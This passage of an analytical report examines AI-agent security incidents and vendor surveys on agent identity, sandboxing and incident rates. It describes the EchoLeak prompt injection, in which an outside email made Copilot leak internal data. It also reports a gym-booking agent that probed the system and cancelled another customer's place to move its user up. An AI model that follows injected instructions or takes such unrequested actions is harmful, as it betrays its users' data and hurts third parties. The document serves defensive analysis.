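The case also complicates a simple argument for putting identity first, because Drift already had its own identity. Larsen and colleagues advise customers to check their logs for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user". That identity helped the investigation. Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company that had the text of its support cases stolen, reconstructed the thieves' actions almost to the second, even though they had deleted the record of their export job. But the name in the log didn't distinguish the thieves from Drift during the theft.

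A short token lifetime might have done little to stop the final export. Cloudflare's timeline shows that the export ran from 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 on 17 August, or 3 minutes and 22 seconds, so even a five-minute token would have lasted long enough. A short lifetime could still have disrupted the attack earlier, because the thieves had first logged in almost five days before the export and spent hours exploring. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

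Okta also used Drift, and the thieves tried a stolen token on its Salesforce system. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. The company calls this restriction the most important control in preventing a breach. Okta sells identity products, so it had no obvious commercial reason to credit an address list. However, the same post promotes Okta's support for DPoP, which would tie a token to the program that requested it.

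CyberScoop contrasts Okta with Zscaler, another Drift customer, which lost customer and internal data to the same attackers in the same period. The two companies may have differed in other ways, but the explanation for Okta's escape doesn't depend on the comparison. Okta's own logs show that someone tried to use a stolen token from an address that wasn't on the list.

Both defences depend on the thieves acting from outside the supplier's systems, but these thieves had been inside Drift's cloud environment. If they had sent their requests from Drift's servers, the addresses would have looked right, and if Drift had stored private keys beside the tokens, they might have taken those as well. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes such controls as making attacks harder and giving defenders more time, which is more accurate than saying they prevent attacks. That post followed a second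 wave of thefts that began in October 2025, when attackers stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight, and again failed to get into Okta's systems.

The Vercel (2026) breach also began with a supplier. Vercel runs websites and applications for other companies. One of its employees had used an AI tool made by Context AI. An attacker who had broken into Context AI took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached an internal environment holding customers' settings.

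Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) explains how the employee's access became so broad. The tool let AI agents act in a user's other applications. Vercel wasn't a Context customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a company account and chosen "Allow All". Vercel's Google configuration appears to have let an individual employee grant such broad access.

Narrower permissions would probably have left the attacker with less to use. A rule in Vercel's Google system requiring an administrator to approve such grants could have blocked this one at the start. One limit at the resource does seem to have worked. Vercel lets customers mark a stored setting as sensitive so that nobody can read it back, and the settings it reports as exposed lacked that mark.

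The Vercel case is also the strongest of the five for starting with an inventory. A list of the company's approved agents would have missed a tool that one employee had signed up for alone, but a search of the access employees had granted to outside applications could have found it. Context AI needed an inventory too. It discovered the intrusion in March and closed the affected cloud environment, but learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens. Closing the environment would not by itself have cancelled the copied tokens.

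The case belongs with the stolen credentials. A single attacker broke into a series of accounts and gained more access at each step. This resembles growing authority, but no agent delegated work to another.

### Moltbook's exposed keys

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that anyone could read and change the platform's whole database because it lacked a rule limiting who could see which records. The database contained API keys for about 1.5 million agents, and anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. Moltbook's team closed the last gap a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted them. Wiz reports that the keys were exposed, but not that anyone used them.

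Every agent on Moltbook had its own key, but these distinct identities did not protect anyone. Limiting access to the database itself would have prevented the exposure. A better login method would have solved only part of the problem. If Moltbook had stored public keys instead of secret ones, a stranger who read the database could not have used them to log in. But the stranger could also change records, and might have replaced an agent's public key with their own.

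The platform had a second weakness, which belongs in the row for impostors. It had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI system at all, and Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million accounts, or roughly

1,500,000 ÷ 17,000 ≈ 88

agents each. People could post as agents with a simple script. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes the combination of weak verification and poor key management as making impersonation possible on a large scale.

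A certificate could have stopped one account from pretending to be another by showing that a post came from the program registered as a certain agent. But a person can tell a genuine agent what to write, so a site that wants to exclude people also needs evidence that the agent came up with the post itself.

### EchoLeak and the gym

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, reports that researchers at the security company Aim found Copilot could follow instructions in an email from outside the organisation when it retrieved the message. It could then disclose internal information without the employee clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, note that the attack had to bypass several safeguards, including Microsoft's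 filter for injected instructions.

Only employees could use Copilot. That identity check worked, but it didn't prevent the attack because the attacker only had to send an email. Ravia argues that text from outside an organisation should not be able to make a model use data from inside it. A system could enforce this by tracking where each instruction came from, as CaMeL and Fides do. Narrower access to files would have reduced what Copilot could leak, but would not have stopped the attack.

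Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, so even a company with a perfect inventory of its agents would have had to wait for Microsoft's fix or stop using the service. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it outside research. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that injected text could get past a major product's defences in 2025, but not that anyone used it to steal data.

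The gym case involved no attacker. OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* quotes the user, Andrew Bird, as writing, "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful." According to Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, Bird was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent tested the booking system, found that it could cancel other people's places, and removed the person in first position, which moved Bird up to third.

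The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) relates the case to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves a goal but conflicts with what the user intended. Bird's question, "Can you move me up?", was also ambiguous. It could be a request for information or for action, and an employee who took it as a request for action would probably have phoned the gym.

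Neither proof of the agent's identity nor a sandbox would have helped, because the agent was acting for a genuine customer and needed access to the gym's website. Bird could have required the agent to ask before each change, and ASD recommends that people review and approve agents' actions where other users may be affected. But the booking software lacked the strongest control, a rule that customers may cancel only their own reservations. That rule would have stopped both the agent and any dishonest human customer.

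ASD advises organisations that develop software to scan it for vulnerabilities and use appropriate authentication. The scan might have found this flaw. Authentication alone would not have fixed it, because it would confirm that a request came from Bird's account, but the system would still not compare that account with the reservation.

### The three views against the cases

Separate identities would have helped little in these cases, since Drift and Moltbook's agents already had them. Tying tokens to private keys would have helped more, at least against the thieves who had tokens but not keys, which favours the more elaborate part of the identity programme. This doesn't contradict the argument from the ten agents, which concerned control inside one company. These thieves came from outside and used identities that companies had already issued.

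The cases support enforcement outside the model, but mostly at the resource. Okta's address list worked, and a database rule at Moltbook or an ownership check at the gym would have prevented the main failure in each case. A sandbox around the agent would have had little effect at Drift, Moltbook or the gym. A company that took "enforcement first" to mean buying sandboxes would not have prevented most of these failures, although it would be better protected against a coding agent that tries to upload credentials.

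The organisation with the most to lose often doesn't control the resource. Bird couldn't fix the gym's software, and Copilot's customers couldn't fix Copilot. Okta could use an address list because Salesforce offered one, and Okta says many other suppliers don't. An inventory can at least record these dependencies, so a company knows which supplier to press for a control or which agent to do without.

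### What five cases can show

Each incident can show that a failure is possible, or that a control held or didn't hold in one setting. The five together can't show which failure is most common, and even the ranking among them depends on what is counted. Stolen credentials account for two of the five incidents, or three with Moltbook's exposed keys. They account for almost all the affected organisations, because Okta puts the victims of the Drift thefts alone at more than 700. But the gym incident is the only one in which an agent's own choice did confirmed harm to somebody.

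Some failures are also more likely to become public than others. The Drift thefts were very unlikely to stay private, because investigators had to warn hundreds of Drift customers. Security companies look for flaws such as EchoLeak and publish what they find. But a company whose invoice agent renews the wrong subscription has no particular reason to tell anyone. Okta's blocked attempt is public only because Okta chose to describe it.

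Shared logins hide agents' failures even from the companies that use them. Members of the OpenID Foundation's working group reported insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, and private equity firms whose assistants read acquisition documents with the partners' credentials. If one of the insurers' agents misjudged a claim, the log would record the mistake as the adjuster's. The failures that are hardest to count may therefore be most common at companies that have done the least about agent identity.

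The absence of any case of growing authority proves very little. Even if the five incidents were a random sample, a kind of failure that made up 45% of all incidents would be missing from the sample about one time in twenty, because

(1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 0.05.

The sample isn't random, and this failure is unusually hard to detect. The OpenID Foundation warns that when a request passes through several agents, the last service may be able to identify only the final agent, not the person who started the task or the agents in between.

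## What surveys show about current practice

Surveys can count failures that companies do not disclose, such as an agent renewing the wrong subscription. Between September 2025 and mid-2026, security companies, an industry body and a news outlet questioned about 3,000 executives, engineers and security staff in nine surveys. Between 18% and 88% of organisations reported an incident involving AI agents, depending on the survey and on what counted as an incident.

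### Who asked whom

The Cloud Security Alliance ran three of the nine surveys. Strata Identity paid for *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), Aembit paid for a report by Baron (2026), and Zenity paid for the survey behind *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Each sponsor also helped write the questions, and the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

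Five of the nine surveys came from companies that sell related products. Gravitee (2026) and Teleport (2026) each commissioned one, and Akeyless described another in *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security*. Okta commissioned two, *AI Agents at Work 2026* and *Global CISO Insights 2026* (CISO means chief information security officer). The ninth survey is VentureBeat's *The agent security gap*, whose text a startup site has reposted.

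| Survey | Respondents | When | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Strata | 285 IT and security professionals | Sept–Oct 2025 | Identity software |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | Sept and Nov 2025 | Agent security |
| Gravitee | 750 technology chiefs and vice presidents | Dec 2025 | Agent and API management |
| Teleport | 205 infrastructure and security leaders | Dec 2025 | Identity for infrastructure |
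| Baron, for Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals | Jan 2026 | Identity for agents and workloads |
| Okta, executives | 292 executives, plus 492 office workers | March 2026 | Identity software |
| Okta, security chiefs | 306 CISOs and similar | June 2026 | Identity software |
| VentureBeat | 107 organisations with over 100 employees | June 2026 | No sponsor named |
| Akeyless | 400 IT and security leaders | Published 2026 | Credential storage and identity |

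The size of Gravitee's sample is uncertain. Its press release gives 750 people, but OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* gives 919 for a Gravitee report with the same title and headline figure. There may have been two rounds of the survey, or the respondents to a single round may have been counted in two ways.

Eight of the nine surveys had a sponsor who would gain if readers concluded that their agents were badly controlled. This probably affected the choice of questions, though it doesn't make the answers false. The identity vendors' published findings are mostly about credentials, access and visibility, so the gaps they found are mostly identity gaps. VentureBeat included a separate section on isolation and found a gap there too.

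None of the nine surveys reports using a random sample. VentureBeat warns that its respondents selected themselves and calls its results directional. Even a random sample of 107 respondents would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points on a figure near 50%.

### Do agents have their own identities?

Baron asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action. Respondents could give several answers:

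| Answer | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

These add up to 174%, so many organisations use more than one method. Baron concludes that most agents borrow an identity, but the survey question counted organisations rather than agents. A company with 99 properly identified agents and one on a shared account would tick both boxes. Because of the overlap, the share of organisations with any borrowing could be anywhere from 43%, if all those that let agents use human accounts also used shared ones, to 74%, if none did both.

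The answers in VentureBeat's June survey also overlap. Of the 107 organisations, 32% said every agent has its own managed identity, 48% said some do but many share credentials, and 32% said agents mostly run on shared keys or on accounts belonging to people or services. Seventy-four organisations (69%) gave at least one of the last two answers. About 34 gave the first, but VentureBeat puts only 22 in its group of organisations where every agent has its own identity. About a dozen therefore seem to have said both that every agent has its own identity and that some agents share.

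Only 21% of the security chiefs Okta surveyed said they govern agents through shared credentials or broad service accounts, far below VentureBeat's 69%. But Okta's other answers, such as treating agents exactly like employees or leaving them to whichever team deployed them, seem to describe an organisation's main approach, while VentureBeat counted any sharing. A company that gives most of its agents their own identities but has one old shared key would appear in VentureBeat's figure and probably not in Okta's.

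Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), a summary of Gravitee's report, states that 21.9% of respondents treat agents as identities in their own right and 45.6% use shared API keys.

Some organizations require unique identities for AI agents but don't always enforce the rule. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* describes an August 2026 survey by the research firm EMA, in which 54.5% of respondents required unique identities and enforced the rule. Another 32.2% had the rule but didn't enforce it consistently. Counting everyone with the rule gives about 87%, which overstates how many consistently enforce it.

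Practice may be improving. In a later survey, 49% of organisations gave each agent a unique identity, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain*. Nearly two-thirds of fleets still had some sharing, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic security*. These figures total well over 100%, so some respondents must again have given both answers.

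### How do agents log in?

Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that 44% of respondents in the Strata survey "use or plan to use" static API keys and 43% usernames and passwords. On its own blog, Strata leaves out "or plan to use" and says that 44% use static keys. Only 71% of respondents had agents in production or in a pilot, so up to 29 of those 44 percentage points could come from organisations with no agents running.

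Akeyless reports that every organisation it surveyed uses some form of persistent credential for agents, and only 45% use any short-lived ones. But Akeyless counts OAuth tokens and service accounts as persistent. Many OAuth access tokens expire within an hour, and any company that connects an agent to an outside service is likely to have some kind of OAuth token, so the 100% figure doesn't show how many companies depend on keys that last for months. Teleport's finding that 67% rely on static credentials for AI systems is more informative, as is Akeyless's finding that only 44% know where all their agents' credentials are stored.

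A third of Baron's respondents didn't know how often their organisation replaces agents' credentials. Another 20% said continuously or at each use, 17% daily or weekly, 21% monthly or less often, and 9% rarely or never. Some respondents may not have known because their job doesn't include credentials. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that four in ten companies had not yet worked out how agents log in.

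Baron also asked how much engineering time it takes to set up and maintain authentication for a typical agent. The most common estimate, from 23% of respondents, was one to three days. At that rate, a company whose ten agents share one key would need roughly 10 to 30 days of work to give each its own login. But 20% estimated four to ten days per agent, 7% estimated more than ten, and 32% did not know.

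### Is there a registry, and who did what?

In the Strata survey, 21% of organisations had a registry of agents that updates in real time, and another 32% had records that don't. Together, 53% had some kind of list, which is enough for a first ranking of agents by possible harm. A further 32% planned to build a registry within a year, and 8% had none.

A list can also be incomplete. Fewer than half of Okta's security chiefs (47%) were confident that they could identify every agent in their environment, and fewer than 30% strongly agreed that they could. In a separate survey with the company Token Security, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 82% of organisations had unknown agents. According to Claw Times, 68% of the respondents were highly confident in their visibility. At least

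82% + 68% − 100% = 50%

must therefore have been highly confident and also had unknown agents. Some of them may have had good reason, since a company with better search tools finds more agents that it didn't know about.

Reported confidence in login systems depends heavily on how the answers are counted. Only 18% of Strata's respondents were "highly confident" that their systems could manage agents' identities, while 96% of Okta's executives were confident that theirs could secure non-human identities. Including the Strata respondents who were moderately or slightly confident raises the 18% to 82%. The rest of the gap may be because Okta surveyed executives instead of the people who run the systems.

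Results on tracing vary for similar reasons. In Baron's survey, 69% agreed that they can trace an agent's actions to "the underlying context or initiator", but only 25% agreed strongly. The latter figure is close to the 28% in the Strata survey who could reliably trace actions to a human or a system across all environments. The share who can always trace actions to a person is probably lower, since "a human or a system" includes cases where the trace ends at another program.

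Baron also found that 32% can "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's. The headline of the Cloud Security Alliance's press release omits "very" and says that more than two-thirds cannot clearly distinguish them, which would include anyone who answered "mostly clearly."

Figures are lower when the question is stricter. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 49% of organisations can audit every action their agents take, while 70% let agents act without a person's approval. *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (Radar Digital) describes a Salt Security survey in which 12.5% of respondents fully track agents' actions. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports that 26% of the 300 business leaders surveyed by Arkose Labs were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident.

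Arkose also has data on agents' visits to websites, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory or confidence. Of the agent sessions it classified as legitimate, 97.7% carried no verified statement of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose sells bot detection and classified the sessions itself, but the figure suggests that very few shops receive anything like the signed requests that Visa's protocol uses.

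### Are risky agents isolated?

In VentureBeat's June survey, 49% of organisations enforced limited permissions while agents ran, 47% monitored agents, and 30% isolated their highest-risk agents in sandboxes. In the later survey, 65% enforced permissions but only 18% isolated risky agents, and 8% did both. Of the organisations that gave each agent its own identity, only 11 also isolated the risky ones. The summary describes this as organisations putting identity before containment, although they may have found identities easier to buy or add to their existing systems.

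In Baron's survey, 59% of respondents controlled sensitive actions with policy restrictions and 53% with human approval. The survey also found that 39% relied only on logging and later monitoring, and 32% used checks while the agent was running. EMA found that 34.2% evaluate an agent's authorization when it attempts an action, while the others rely on periodic reviews or standing permissions. Depending on the question, a third to two-thirds of organisations had some enforcement on running agents.

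Many organisations would be slow to stop a rogue agent. Only 26% of the security chiefs Okta surveyed said they could revoke such an agent's access within minutes, and 55% within hours. Baron asked respondents which methods they would use and let them choose several. 49% would disable the agent's identity, 49% would revoke its tokens and 42% would shut down the computing environment where it runs, while 7% had no clear way to revoke access.

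### How many have had an incident?

| Source | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | 88% | Security or privacy incidents, experienced or suspected |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Token Security | 65% | Incidents involving agents |
| EMA, in SecureWorld | 65% | Agents acting out of scope: 29% with harm, 36% near-misses |
| Teleport | 59% | AI-related incidents, experienced or strongly suspected |
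| Okta, executives | 58% | AI-related security issues or close calls |
| VentureBeat | 54% | 18% confirmed incidents, 36% near-misses |
| Salt Security, in Radar Digital | 49.8% | Unauthorised operations, reported or suspected |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 47% | Incidents involving agents |

Near-misses and suspected incidents account for much of the spread in these figures. Two-thirds of VentureBeat's 54% were near-misses, caught before they did harm. Headlines tend to omit this distinction. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports EMA's combined figure, and OODA Loop says that 88% of Gravitee's respondents "reported AI agent security incidents", without mentioning that this includes respondents who only suspected one.

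But near-misses can't explain all of the difference between surveys, because Token Security's 65% and Zenity's 47% are both figures for incidents. They probably differ partly because respondents apply the word "incident" differently. Claw Times lists unintended actions in business processes among the consequences in the Token Security survey. The gym booking would fit that description, but a security team at the gym might classify it as a software bug.

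Surveys also differ on what an agent is. Okta asked executives about autonomous systems that act without human intervention and gave Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples, although many employees use both mainly as assistants. Teleport counts compliance automation and communication between machines as AI in infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, most respondents counted service accounts and API keys as "AI identities", although ordinary software, such as a nightly backup program, uses them too.

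What counts as an agent can greatly affect survey results. Akeyless found that 94% of organisations use agents, and Okta found 92%. But only 19% of the 164 respondents to a survey by the security company NeuralTrust, also titled *The State of AI Agent Security 2026*, used agents for internal workflows. A company that counts every assistant as an agent has many more chances to report an agent incident.

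The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 53% of organisations in the Zenity survey had agents exceed their intended permissions, and that 8% said agents never do. The other 39% gave neither answer. But Zenity's chief executive describes such violations as routine for nine in ten organisations, a figure that seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never".

### Why larger firms report more incidents

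VentureBeat found that 49% of organisations with up to 1,000 employees had an incident or near-miss, compared with 63% of larger ones. Only 20% of the larger organisations isolated their risky agents, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. Size alone could explain both differences, so less isolation did not necessarily cause the extra incidents.

Imagine that every agent has a 6.5% chance of an incident or near-miss in a year, whoever owns it and whether or not it is in a sandbox. A smaller firm has 10 agents and a larger one has 15. The chance of at least one event is

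1 − 0.935¹⁰ ≈ 49% for the smaller firm

1 − 0.935¹⁵ ≈ 64% for the larger one.

Now suppose that the smaller firm has 2 high-risk agents and the larger one has 3, that each has a 59% chance of being in a sandbox, and that a firm says it isolates its high-risk agents only if all of them are in one. The share of firms saying so is

0.59² ≈ 35% for smaller firms

0.59³ ≈ 21% for larger ones.

These are almost exactly VentureBeat's results, even though in the example sandboxes have no effect on incidents and every agent is equally safe. The larger firm just has 50% more agents. Real firms also differ in other ways. Larger ones may have more staff looking for problems, or older systems that are harder to put in a sandbox.

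The pattern could also be chance. The survey included only about 36 larger organisations, so the margin of error is about 20 points for the 14-point difference in incidents and about 17 points for the 15-point difference in isolation. Sandboxes also limit the damage from incidents more than they prevent them, and VentureBeat counted incidents without measuring their severity.

### Does any control go with fewer incidents?

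Teleport reports the largest difference. Of the organisations that said their AI systems had too much access, 76% had experienced or strongly suspected an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to the access each task needed. Teleport calls the amount of access the strongest predictor of security outcomes and concludes that identity is the deciding factor. But limiting access is authorization, so the result is better evidence for least privilege than for stronger proof of identity.

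It may also run in the wrong direction, because the same people reported both the access and the incident. A company that has just had an incident investigates, and often finds that its AI had more access than it needed. A company without an incident may never look. Suppose that 59 of 100 companies have an incident and that access makes no difference to which ones do:

| | Had an incident | No incident | Incident rate |
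|---|---|---|---|
| Says its AI had too much access | 54 | 17 | 54 ÷ 71 ≈ 76% |
| Says its AI had only what it needed | 5 | 24 | 5 ÷ 29 ≈ 17% |
| Total | 59 | 41 | 59% |

Hindsight alone could therefore produce Teleport's result, but only if its effect were strong. About 92% of companies with an incident would have to blame excess access, compared with 41% of the others. It seems more likely that hindsight explains part of the gap and excess access causes some incidents, since an agent that can reach more can damage more. The survey can't show how much of the gap each explains.

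Other results from Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* show why correlations like this should be interpreted cautiously. The incident rate was 72% among organisations that were confident in their AI deployments and 33% among the rest, but the confident organisations may have deployed more AI or given it riskier work. The rate was also 20 points higher among organisations that used static credentials, but they may be the same ones that grant too much access.

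VentureBeat's comparison is closer to the dispute about identity. Of the organisations with shared credentials anywhere, 47 of 74 had an incident or near-miss, or 63.5%. Where every agent had its own identity, the figure was 9 of 22, or 40.9%. VentureBeat calls this an association, not proven causation, but adds that the 23-point difference "suggests significance". If the samples were random, the difference with its 95% margin would be

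63.5% − 40.9% ≈ 23 ± 23 points

so the true difference could be anything from about zero to 46 points. Two more incidents in the small group would have raised its rate to 50%. VentureBeat also says the gap is concentrated in mid-sized firms, which leaves still fewer cases behind it. The finding is a good reason for a larger study, but by itself it doesn't show that separate identities prevent incidents.

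Comparing VentureBeat's earlier and later surveys is also a weak test of whether identity reduces incidents. The share of companies giving every agent its own identity was 49% in the later survey, compared with 32% in the earlier one, while the share reporting incidents or near-misses stayed almost level at 53%. However, the two surveys may have reached different companies, and if the later one also asked about the previous twelve months, many of its incidents would have happened before the companies issued the new identities.

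Okta compares organisations by how mature their identity governance is. Half of the "advanced" ones can revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes, and none struggles to identify and stop one. In the least mature group, 18% can't do it at all. But respondents placed themselves in the advanced group by saying they had automated, real-time access controls and continuous monitoring, so their ability to revoke access quickly almost follows from the definition. The comparison also doesn't include how many incidents each group had.

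None of these surveys shows which control reduces incidents most. Teleport's finding on access and VentureBeat's on shared credentials are the most useful, because they at least compare organisations that have a control with those that don't.

### A study that could answer the question

Most companies can't build every control at once, so researchers could randomly assign which controls each company builds first. One group would start by giving every agent its own key-bound credential. A second would start with sandboxes and network limits, and a third with caps and ownership checks at payment services and databases. A fourth would rank its agents by possible harm and combine several controls on the few most dangerous ones. After a year, every company would add the controls it had missed.

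Random assignment would control for company size, because large and small companies would be spread across all four groups. It would also avoid hindsight bias, because the researchers would record each company's controls before any incident.

The study would need more companies than most of the nine surveys reached. Suppose that 18% of companies have a confirmed incident in a year, as VentureBeat found, and that a better starting point would halve this to 9%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

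7.84 × (0.18 × 0.82 + 0.09 × 0.91) ÷ 0.09² ≈ 222 companies

or almost 900 across the four groups. A smaller effect would require more.

Counting real incidents would also be misleading, because better identity controls make incidents easier to notice. If 20% of companies in each of two groups had an incident, but those with separate identities for agents noticed 80% of theirs and those with shared keys noticed 50%, the reported rates would be 16% and 10%. Separate identities would then appear to increase incidents because they had improved the records.

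The researchers could avoid this with planted tests. They could leave a copied test token in a log, hide an instruction in an invoice, or give an agent an ambiguous job with a subscription about to lapse. They would know how many tests they had run, and could count how many ended in a completed payment or a deleted record and estimate what each would have cost. Tests are also much more frequent than real incidents, so a smaller trial could produce useful results. But the tests would cover only failures that somebody had thought of, so the researchers would still need to collect real incidents, recording confirmed harm and near-misses separately.
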